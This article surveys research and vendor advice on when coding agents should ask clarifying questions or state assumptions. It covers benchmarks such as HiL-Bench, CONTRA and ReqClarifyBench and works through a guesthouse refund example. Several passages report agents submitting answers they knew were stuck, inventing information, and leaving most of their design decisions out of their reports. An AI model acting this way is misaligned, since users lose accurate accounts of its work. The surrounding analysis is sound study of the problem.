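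In Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent can call a tool named `ask_human()`. A language model compares the question with a list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no answer, and no question can resolve more than one blocker. According to the benchmark's public leaderboard, the agent's instructions tell it to use the tool for anything it can't resolve from its surroundings, so low scores don't come from agents being unaware that they could ask.

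### How ASK-F1 scores questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with *ASK-F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, and *recall* is the share of the blockers that it asks about. ASK-F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

| Agent's behaviour on a task with four blockers | Precision | Recall | ASK-F1 |
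|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions that uncover two blockers | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Twenty questions that uncover all four | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| No questions | – | 0 | 0 |

ASK-F1 favours the agent that asks five questions over the one that asks twenty. But the first agent would fail the task because two blockers remain, and only the second could pass. A client might well prefer sixteen wasted questions to software that doesn't work, so ASK-F1 is useful only alongside the pass rate.

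### How often the agents asked well

In the pass rates below, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes. "Complete" means the agent received all the answers at the start, and "may ask" means it had to decide whether to call the tool.

| Model | SQL, complete | SQL, may ask | Software, complete | Software, may ask | ASK-F1, SQL / software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 22% / 33% |
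| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 32% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 45% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 58% / 30% |

The paper's text gives the best scores with the tool as 38% for SQL and 12% for software. These figures differ slightly from those in its table, but the collapse is just as clear.

Much of the failure rate comes from the requirement to resolve every blocker. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the SQL blockers. If it found each one independently at that rate, it would find all four in about 14% of single attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 39.3%, so an agent can notice most gaps and still fail most tasks. The same calculation gives a pass rate of about 1% for GPT-5.4, which found 23% of the SQL blockers. Its actual pass rate was higher, probably because its useful questions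 were concentrated in a minority of the tasks.

GPT-5.4 passed 1% of the software tasks and uncovered 27% of their blockers, while the newer GPT-5.5 passed 32% and uncovered 55%.

### Three ways to fail at asking

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found a different pattern in each family of models.

The GPT models acted on false assumptions and rarely detected that information was missing. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find people with a mentorship badge, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it used a column called `economic_resilience` even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist.

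*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary on Scale AI's blog, reports that in 45% of Claude's alignment failures (cases where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information), Claude knew it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figure comes from only 20 failures on SQL tasks, in runs where Claude had no tool for asking and could only pass by submitting something. With the tool available, the share was still 40%, again of 20 failures.

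Gemini's questions were too broad. It averaged 6.6 per SQL task, and only 36% of them concerned a blocker. On software tasks it averaged 2.7, and 48% were relevant. Claude was the least precise on software tasks, with 4.7 questions per task and 26% relevant. Trinh and colleagues describe each family's pattern as stable across both kinds of work, but judging by these numbers, the way a model asks seems to depend partly on the task.

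### Rewarding questions directly

The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open-weight model, separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of the blockers it had uncovered, but no reward for passing the tests.

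Under these rules, the five-question agent in the ASK-F1 example would score 0.8, the twenty-question agent 0.6 and an agent that asks nothing 0. With four blockers, a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new blocker, so even a question that probably won't uncover one can be worth asking.

A chart in *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale AI's website, gives the results on 30 other tasks of each kind.

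| Tasks | ASK-F1 before | ASK-F1 after | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. ASK-F1 appears to have risen to about 12% on software tasks after training on SQL alone, and to about 30% on SQL tasks after training on software alone. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself.

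The improvement in asking is large. Because the reward did not depend on the tests, the rise in pass rates suggests that better questions led to better solutions. But with 30 tasks, the rise amounts to about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks passed. The transfer result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to ask more in general. That would have raised its score on both kinds of work, because every task contained at least three blockers and the model uncovered very few before training. Testing the trained model on fully specified tasks would show whether it had also learned when not to ask. Sun and colleagues did include precise issues, and their agent held back from asking on those, which is better evidence of judgement.

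Rewarding questions doesn't always work. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested a bonus for questions that repair a gap in a conversation with agents that handle requests such as bookings. The bonus made no difference to success on new tasks. It gave the agent information beyond the task score in only 2% to 7% of the groups of attempts. The agents asked often enough but couldn't tell which requirement was still open. HiL-Bench's reward may have worked because its tasks have many gaps and the untrained model found few of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead trains a model on which questions matter.

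### Whether silent guessing is learned

HiL-Bench provides fair evidence that training can make a model guess less, but little evidence about why models guess in the first place. Trinh and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their earlier training. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask in *Ambig-SWE* is consistent with training that never rewarded questions, but that study didn't trace the cause. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same issues, one with a user to ask and one without, and then test both with a user available. The maths experiment is the closest to this test, and it supports the incentive argument as it applies to admitting ignorance.

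Training an agent to ask better questions may also help less with real people than with simulated users. Sun and colleagues trained their agent only to locate functions, then tested it on fixing whole issues. On 100 vague issues with a simulated user, the training raised its success rate from 29% to about 36%. When 33 people with programming experience worked with the agents, the trained agent resolved 71% of the issues and the original resolved 70%. People rated the trained agent higher (3.75 against 3.45), but some complained of excessive or generic questions.

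None of these experiments tests whether training on issue fixing transfers to new projects. They test transfer from locating functions to fixing issues, which both involve existing codebases, and between SQL and software tasks, which both give the agent something to explore. Each blocker also has one stored answer, whereas the owner of the booking site may not have decided on a refund policy yet.

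When Opus 4.6 couldn't see the databases, its recall fell to 11%, because many gaps became apparent only when a request was compared with existing data. An agent starting from an empty folder has no such data, which gives some reason to doubt that skill at asking about issues would carry over fully to new software. However, a request for a whole booking site has many gaps that are visible from the start. Researchers could test this by training an agent to ask about issues, then giving it requests for new software and scoring both its questions and the finished program.

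## Choosing between looking it up, asking and assuming

An agent that notices a missing detail can look for the answer in the project, ask the user, or pick an answer and carry on. A sensible order is:

1. Search the code, the tests and the documents. A search costs the user no effort, and an existing project often contains the answer.
2. If the answer isn't there, estimate how likely the best guess is to be right and how much work a wrong guess would waste.
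3. Ask if the expected waste is greater than the cost of a question. Otherwise, make the assumption and tell the user about it.

If the agent reports an assumption instead of guessing silently, the user has a chance to correct it before more work depends on it.

### When a question pays for itself

Let *w* be the chance that the best guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work, *a* the chance that the user can answer, and *Q* the cost of the question. Assuming costs *w* × *R* on average. Asking always costs *Q*, and if the user can't answer, the agent has to guess anyway, which adds (1 − *a*) × *w* × *R*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

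*w* × *R* × *a* > *Q*.

The examples below use invented figures and take a question to cost the user three minutes.

| Missing detail | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of redoing the work | Chance the user can answer | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail in a bug fix | 10% | 10 minutes | 100% | 1 minute | Assume |
| The refund policy of a new booking site | 40% | 5 hours | 100% | 2 hours | Ask |
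| "Which database do you want?" | 2% | 5 hours | 10% | 36 seconds | Assume |
| "Does any other program need to read these records?" | 2% | 5 hours | 80% | 4.8 minutes | Ask |

If a wrong guess would waste ten minutes, a question is worth asking only when the guess has more than a 30% chance of being wrong, but if it would waste five hours, a 1% chance is enough. The same agent can therefore reasonably ask few questions about bug reports and many about new projects.

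Both database questions are about the risk that the client's accountant has software that reads only one kind of database. The business owner probably can't name a database but can say what the accountant uses. Rewording the question changes the decision about whether to ask because it makes an answer more likely.

The rule treats each detail separately, although several wrong guesses can compound and one interruption can cover several questions. It also depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that is wrongly confident about the refund policy will put *w* at 2% and see much less reason to ask.

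### Looking it up

A detail missing from the request may still be in the project, but current agents often fail to recover it. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java codebases, of which 113 are bug fixes and 50 are new features. It lists the requirements that each request left implicit, an average of 4.5 per task, and sorts them into six categories. The categories are based on interviews with ten experienced engineers about what developers need to know before they start. The agents can't ask anyone questions, so they must infer or guess every implicit requirement.

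One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. According to the bug report, importing a tab-separated file removes spaces from the ends of values even when the user has turned that option off. The report doesn't mention comma-separated files, which the same part of the program imports, but the fix must not change how it imports them. An agent that reads the importer can see that tab-separated files have their own branch of the code and change only that branch.

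The researchers ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with each of six models, twice on every task. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. For each failure, a language model compared the record of the agent's work with the reference requirements and plan, and attributed the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Its attributions matched those of human reviewers on 46 of 50 failures.

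| Stage at which the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Agents failed at the requirements or planning stage in 46.7% of all runs, which is about two thirds of the failures. Two combinations of agent and model with almost the same resolve rate could fail for different reasons. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex resolved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%, but Codex misunderstood the requirements in 26.4% of its runs and Claude Code in 40.5%. Codex failed more often at the coding stage. A developer would therefore need to improve different things in each agent.

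The method probably exaggerates the share of requirement failures. When an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the method counts only the requirement failure, because the requirements stage comes first. The researchers also reconstructed the implicit requirements partly from the developers' finished change and the discussion around it, which the agent cannot see. Some of the missed requirements may therefore be underspecified in the sense that the auditors of SWE-Bench Pro used, and the agent could not have found them by searching. The study doesn't separate these from requirements that a careful search would have recovered.

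Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's record. OpenCode covered the least of the three agents (for example, 43.8% of the places to edit, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code) but had the highest average resolve rate, at 33.0%. This measure is harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect how much an agent writes down about its plans.

### Which answers help, and which ones users can give

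If the project doesn't contain the answer, the agent needs to know whether the information would help and whether the user has it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both questions in *Asking What Matters*. They read annotators' comments on 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues and found six kinds of missing information. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 Verified issues three times, removing different kinds of information each time, and gave 700 of the rewrites to a coding agent that could not ask questions. The agent resolved 23.7% of the rewrites, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

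The researchers measured how much each of the six kinds of information mattered using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the members of a team. Here, the value of each kind of information is the average change in a statistical model's prediction of whether the agent will succeed when that kind is added to each possible combination of the others. The second column of the table gives each kind's share of the total. The other two columns show what GPT-5 and CLARITI, a model the researchers trained, asked about.

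| Kind of information | Share of importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information, such as a stack trace | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

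The margins of error overlap, so the researchers treat the order as only indicative. The values are averages of absolute size, so they show how strongly each kind of information affected the prediction but not whether it helped. Still, the low rank of expected behaviour fits the older survey by Bettenburg and colleagues, in which developers found stack traces far more helpful than expected behaviour. The paper also claims that the most important information isn't what reports most often omit, but this is less certain because its text and table disagree. In the text, 65% of the 112 issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while in the table the two figures are reversed.

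This ranking applies to bug reports. When a user requests a new booking site, there is no error message to ask for, and nearly all the missing information is about expected behaviour.

To study which questions users can answer, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the information and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four features:

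- They asked for something the user could copy and send, such as a stack trace, and not for the order in which internal components run.
- They asked for an exact value, such as the Python version, and not for an opinion about the best version.
- They were narrow, asking for a ten-line script that shows the fault and not for a description of the whole system.
- They asked the user to do or observe something, such as running the tests, and not to predict the effect of a redesign.

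The researchers then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions, before a separate agent starts any work on the code. Its reward has four equal parts: questions must not repeat what the issue already says, must not be generic, must be answerable, and should concern the kinds of information that ranked highest. A simulated user answered the questions from the full issue.

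| Questions written by | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full issue | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between the shortened and full issues, and GPT-5 closed 69%. That is a difference of three of the 250 test issues, so the two are about equally good. More importantly, CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. In one case it asked none, while GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the issue and GPT-5 asked only for information the user didn't have.

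Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable. At that rate, a question that takes three minutes is worth asking only if an answer is expected to save at least eight. The 37% is only a rough guide, because a real reporter might know more or less than the issue contains.

Removing the reward for answerability cut CLARITI's resolve rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text, but their figures only weakly support this. Without that reward, 34.1% of CLARITI's questions were still answerable. The share was about the same for GPT-5 nano, yet its questions raised the resolve rate to 29.6%. Something else about that version of CLARITI must have contributed to its poor result.

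### Checking whether the answer would change the program

A question is pointless if the agent would write the same program whatever the answer. Researchers have used this idea to decide when an agent should ask, by generating several programs and comparing how the programs behave.

An early version, *ClarifyGPT* (2023), by Mu, Shi and colleagues, generates several programs from one request and runs them all on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous and writes questions about it. The researchers first tested it with GPT-4 and ten human participants, then built a simulated user so they could repeat the test without people on four sets of short exercises.

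Disagreement between the programs gives a rough estimate of *w* in the rule. If six out of ten programs refund a late cancellation and four don't, the agent's best guess is far from certain. However, the programs can also disagree because some contain bugs, in which case ClarifyGPT asks about a clear request. If the model makes the same unfounded assumption every time, the programs can all agree, and ClarifyGPT doesn't ask.

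*CONTRA* avoids the second problem by starting from the question. Its method has four steps:

1. It lists as many possible questions as it can and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. To reject a question as already answered, it must cite the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it generates three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts if at least two of the three programs agree on it. The question survives if the two groups give different outputs for at least one input.
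4. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, and after each reply it drops those that no longer need an answer.

The refund question is worth keeping because its answer determines whether the program returns or keeps the customer's money after a late cancellation. A question about what to name an internal variable can be dropped, since the answer wouldn't change what the program does.

The researchers tested CONTRA on *ClarifyCodeBench*, a benchmark that several of them had built earlier that year. To build it, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming exercises and changed nothing else, so the deleted text supplies the correct answer to each key question. One exercise asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

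The exercises need 1.65 questions on average, but without special help five of the six models asked fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29. In exercises with two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when it reasoned more before answering. The models were best at noticing missing units or numerical precision and worst at noticing missing rules for comparing items or ordering events.

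*CONTRA* repeated the test with four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed five questions per exercise. The table gives the averages. F1 combines the other two columns the same way ASK-F1 does.

| Method | Questions that concerned a gap | Gaps asked about | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| A second agent watches for gaps (*Ask or Assume?*) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
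| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

ClarifyGPT asked about more gaps than the other two earlier methods, but it wasted five out of six of its questions. CONTRA asked about more gaps than ClarifyGPT and wasted a smaller share of its questions, although it still missed most of the gaps.

Better questions hardly improved the programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of the final programs passed all their tests, compared with 56.1% for the best earlier method. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 64.0%. On 419 exercises, that is a difference of about five programs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and three for GPT-5.5.

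One reason may be that CONTRA checks whether the answer matters but not how likely the agent is to guess it. If the request doesn't say whether to print each result on its own line, the two answers give different outputs, so CONTRA keeps the question. But nearly every such exercise prints results on separate lines, so the agent would probably have guessed correctly. In the rule's terms, CONTRA confirms that *R* is above zero but ignores *w*.

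The benchmark itself may be another reason, because some of its deletions don't leave a real gap in the requirements. In one exercise, the program starts with a stack of 100 cards and handles at most 100 instructions, some of which remove a card. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but that follows from the numbers, so an agent doesn't need to ask. The failed program shown as an example started with an empty stack, although the text still specified 100 cards. In another exercise, they deleted a worked example from a request for the shortest palindrome. The model's palindrome was too long, although the instruction to find the shortest one apparently remained. Both failures look like careless reading, and a method that rightly declined to ask would lose marks.

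CONTRA also takes a lot of computation, since it writes six programs to check one question. A lighter version checks only the questions it is about to ask, which cut the number of checks by between 66% and 96%. Its F1 stayed within two points of the original for three of the four models but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini. Writing six trial programs is practical for a twenty-line function, but writing six trial versions of a whole booking site would take far more computation. An agent could still write out what each answer would change.

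### The case for each policy

Many people who set up coding agents choose a general policy instead of estimating the downsides of each option for every detail. The agent either states an assumption and proceeds, or asks first.

One reason to proceed without asking is to save the user's time. A question interrupts whatever the user is doing, and if nobody is watching, the agent may wait for hours. If it stops at eleven at night to ask about a date format, the user finds a question the next morning instead of software. The agent's time is also much cheaper than a programmer's, so the main burden of redoing work is the time the user spends finding the mistake, explaining it and checking the correction. Five hours of rework by the agent might take only 20 minutes of the user's attention. Many clients also find it easier to judge a working page than to answer an abstract question, which was Brooks's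 reason for recommending prototypes.

These points mean a wrong guess does less harm, but they don't always change the decision. If a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes of the owner's attention, guessing still takes eight minutes on average, which is more than the three minutes a question takes.

The argument for asking first is that later work depends on earlier choices. A refund policy, for example, affects the payment code, the confirmation emails and the monthly accounts. If the agent guesses the policy wrong, correcting it later means finding every place that relied on it. The mistake can also have effects outside the code, such as refunds already paid to customers who weren't entitled to them.

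Stating assumptions reduces this risk only if the agent reports them and the user understands the report. *CONTRA* provides some evidence that agents report them poorly. It introduces an add-on for Claude Code that reviews each finished change and lists the decisions in it, and tests the add-on on 40 small tasks from six Python projects. Without the add-on, Claude Code reported 70 decisions, but it explained what the request had left open, what it had chosen and what the alternative was for only two of them. With the add-on, 31 of 67 reported decisions included all three. A separate review of the code found 116 decisions that the agent's own report had left out, 44% of the total.

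The comparison favours the add-on because its format requires exactly the items the researchers counted. The same model also helped to produce and grade the reports. Still, two out of 70 is low enough to suggest that "assume and say so" often turns into silent guessing unless something makes the agent state its assumptions. The researchers didn't test whether developers read the longer reports or caught more mistakes.

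In one of their demonstrations, a developer asked for support for Brotli, a compression format, in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent reported that it had added Brotli where available and updated the documentation. It didn't mention that Brotli needs version 1.25 of another library, urllib3, while Requests still accepts version 1.21.1. Someone with an older version would read that Brotli works and find that it doesn't. If the agent had pointed this out, the developer could have raised the minimum version, added a warning or accepted the limitation.

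### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's published advice has mostly favoured assuming over asking, though with more exceptions over time. In 2025, OpenAI suggested telling GPT-5 to choose the most reasonable assumption and document it afterwards rather than ask the user to confirm it, "as you can always adjust later". In a later prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told the agent to implement with reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked".

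According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask instead of assuming, particularly when the answer could materially change the result. The guide warns that Astra may therefore stop when the user expected it to continue, and offers prompts that push it to act. One prompt tells it to finish all the work it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user has something concrete to approve.

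The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, tells developers to have the agent make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. It should stop to ask only in four situations:

- the scope of the task changes significantly;
- the agent is concretely blocked;
- there is a decision that the user needs to resolve;
- the next action is irreversible or destructive.

Most of these fit the rule. An irreversible action makes a mistake very damaging, and a significant change of scope puts a lot of work at risk. The third situation is much vaguer. An agent has to judge whether a refund policy is a decision for the user, and if it regards the policy as a routine detail, it will follow the guide and guess.

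The guide also describes a tool that developers can give the agent so that it can send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the agent could ask about refunds and build the calendar in the meantime. This avoids the waiting time, but the user still spends three minutes on the question.

For complex, ambiguous or hard-to-describe work, such as the booking site request, OpenAI's advice on Codex is much closer to asking first. It suggests that users either switch on Plan mode, in which the agent gathers context and asks questions before it starts coding, or ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions.

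Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. The company treats these questions as a safety measure as well as a convenience, because an agent that stops when it is unsure gives a person the chance to intervene. But it opposes requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

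### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's study also sampled 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and users interrupted it in 7.1%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

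| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test output or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
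| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Asking more on complex tasks is consistent with the rule, since those tasks have more work at stake. But Anthropic warns against reading too much into this pattern. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as Plan Mode may raise the numbers. Claude also classified the sessions, and Anthropic couldn't check them by hand for privacy reasons.

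Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share also held for the most complex tasks, Claude would have asked such a question in about 2% of turns, close to the 1–2% that *SWE-chat* reports for agents. Users supplied context or corrections in almost a third of their interruptions. Some of these must have been answers to questions the agent could have asked, but the data don't show how many.

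Short turns help explain why proceeding often works well. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A user who sees the result that quickly loses little if the agent guessed wrong, and may prefer correcting it to answering a question. But by January 2026, about one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice the figure from three months earlier. In a turn that long, the agent can build on a wrong assumption for most of an hour before the user sees anything.

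## Turning a vague goal into a written specification

Even when an agent asks good questions, the client's answers may contradict each other, be ambiguous or leave out important cases. The agent can find many of these problems by turning the answers into a specification, a written statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check. The client can then correct the specification before any code depends on it.

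### The refund policy, question by question

Suppose the booking site is for a small guesthouse whose guests pay the full price when they book. The agent asks the owner five questions and drafts a requirement from each answer.

| Question | Owner's answer | Draft requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Until when can a guest cancel and get a refund? | "Up to 48 hours before they arrive, they get their money back." | A. A guest who cancels at least 48 hours before arrival gets the price back. |
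| What if they cancel later? | "They get half." | B. A guest who cancels later gets half. |
| Do you keep a deposit? | "A quarter of the price. We never return it." | C. The site never refunds the deposit, which is 25% of the price. |
| What if you have to cancel? | "Then they get everything back." | D. If the guesthouse cancels, the guest gets everything back. |
| Does anyone need to approve refunds? | "Only the big ones." | E. The owner approves big refunds. |

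The draft records every answer accurately, but a programmer couldn't safely build from it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering, lists the qualities of good requirements. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes four criteria from the standard, and the draft has a problem with each of them.

**Consistency** means that no two requirements conflict. If a guest cancels a £200 booking a week ahead, the guest gets £200 back under A, but the owner keeps £50 under C. C also conflicts with D. When the agent points this out, the owner explains that she keeps the deposit only if the guest cancels.

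**Unambiguity** means that each requirement has only one meaning. "Half" could be £100, or £75 if the deposit comes off first. "Arrival" could be the 3 pm check-in time or the moment the guest walks in, and "big" has no amount attached. One test is whether two people working separately would calculate the same refund for the same booking.

**Completeness** means the requirements cover the essential functions, limits and behaviour. The draft doesn't cover a guest who never turns up, a guest who presses "cancel" twice, or a card that has expired since the booking.

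**Correctness** means that the requirements describe what the client wants, which nobody can tell from the text alone. The agent can check by asking about specific cases, such as whether a regular guest who cancels a £200 stay the night before should get £75 back. The receptionist objects because she always waives the deadline for regulars, and the owner decides that staff may keep waiving it.

The revised specification follows. Unless a check gives another price, it uses a £200 booking with check-in on Friday.

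| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| 1. A guest who cancels 48 hours or more before 3 pm on the day of arrival gets the price minus a 25% deposit. | Cancel on Wednesday at 3:00 pm: £150 |
| 2. A guest who cancels after that, but before 3 pm on the day of arrival, gets half as much, unless staff waive the deadline. | Cancel on Wednesday at 3:01 pm: £75 |
| 3. If staff waive the deadline for a late cancellation, the guest gets the amount in requirement 1, and the site records who waived it. | Cancel on Thursday at noon with a waiver: £150, and the record names the receptionist |
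| 4. A guest who has not cancelled before 3 pm on the day of arrival gets nothing. | Cancel on Friday at 3:00 pm: £0 |
| 5. If the guesthouse cancels, the guest gets the full price, including the deposit. | Guesthouse cancels: £200 |
| 6. A refund of more than £300 waits for the owner's approval. The site sends all others to the payment provider at once. | Guest cancels a £400 booking a week ahead: the site sends £300. Same for a £404 booking: £303 waits |
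| 7. The site refunds each booking only once. | Press "cancel" twice: one refund |

The agent can state requirement 7 as an assumption without asking, since no guesthouse wants to pay twice. The owner still has to ask her bank about expired cards, so the specification should list them as an open question. Any sensible design would pass the checks because they don't mention the database or the names of functions.

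The agent needed seven follow-up questions to turn five answers into this specification. It found most of these questions by comparing the answers with each other and looking for missing cases, which is a different task from thinking up the first five questions.

### ReqClarifyBench

Chen and colleagues built ReqClarifyBench to measure how well language models turn a vague goal into a requirements document for a whole program. Published in October 2026, it has 341 tasks from three existing benchmarks: 140 games, 100 small apps and 101 websites. The researchers started with the full requirements and worked backwards:

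1. A language model read each project's materials, such as its description, scoring criteria, tests and reference code, and wrote a requirements document. It had to cite evidence for every requirement.
2. A language model then stripped out the details, leaving only the program's main purpose.
3. Two of the researchers checked each document against the four criteria above. They had the model rewrite any requirement that failed, and confirmed that the vague goal still expressed the purpose.

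The documents contain 193 separate requirements on average. The vague goals average 13 tokens, or about ten words.

The model under test sees only the vague goal. It can question a simulated user, who holds the full document, for up to 20 rounds. It decides when to stop and then writes its own requirements document. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user in one of three styles based on real conversations in SWE-chat. The *Expert Nitpicker* answers precisely and keeps the same goals, the *Vague Requester* leaves many details open, and the *Mind Changer* revises the requirements along the way. These styles account for about 80% of SWE-chat. Two people who read 180 of the simulated conversations identified the intended style 95.8% of the time.

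The first two metrics below score the questions, and the other two score the document.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Question Rate (EQR) | (1/*T*) × Σ I(*c*ₜ > 0) | Share of questions that clarify at least one requirement |
| AvgClarified | (1/*T*) × Σ *c*ₜ | Requirements clarified per question |
| BERTScore F1 | 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) | How similar the document is in meaning to the original |
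| ReqAlign | (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ | Share of the original requirements covered, minus the share contradicted |

*T* is the number of questions, and *c*ₜ is the number of requirements that question *t* clarifies. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *P* and *R* are precision and recall, which BERTScore calculates by matching words with similar meanings in context. *N* is the number of original requirements, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the document covers requirement *i*, 0 if it omits the requirement and −1 if it contradicts it.

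For example, if four questions clarify three, zero, one and zero requirements, EQR is 0.5 and AvgClarified is 1. A document that covers seven of ten requirements, omits two and contradicts one has a ReqAlign of 0.6.

This scoring is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a 50% threshold, so a model gains by guessing whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Its score is the same whether or not it reports that it guessed.

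### Better questions, worse documents

The table gives each model's average over the three kinds of user.

| Model | EQR | AvgClarified | BERTScore F1 | ReqAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.196 | 0.650 | 0.774 | 0.727 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 1.007 | 0.718 | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.266 | 1.039 | 0.717 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.270 | 1.052 | 0.719 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.334 | 1.702 | 0.703 | 0.357 |
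| Qwen3 235B | 0.323 | 1.639 | 0.637 | 0.282 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best document even though its questions were the least productive, while the two least accurate documents came from Gemini and Qwen3, whose questions were the most productive.

This is partly because EQR and AvgClarified are averages per question, so a model that stops early scores better than one that goes on to ask less productive questions. Gemini typically stopped after two or three rounds with every type of user, while GPT-5.6 Sol continued for 14 or 15 rounds with the Vague Requester.

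Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol both stopped after two or three rounds with the Expert Nitpicker. Gemini clarified two and a half times as many requirements per question as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its document scored 0.442, compared with 0.842 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Either GPT-5.6 Sol asked many more questions per round, or it was much better at writing the document. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that a model also has to understand the answers and combine them across several turns.

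Good guessing probably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, since it also had the highest ReqAlign when it couldn't ask questions. Questioning a copy of itself may have given it an advantage, but that can't explain its lead in the runs without questions.

The type of user made a large difference to all six models. These are the averages across models:

| Simulated user | EQR | AvgClarified | ReqAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
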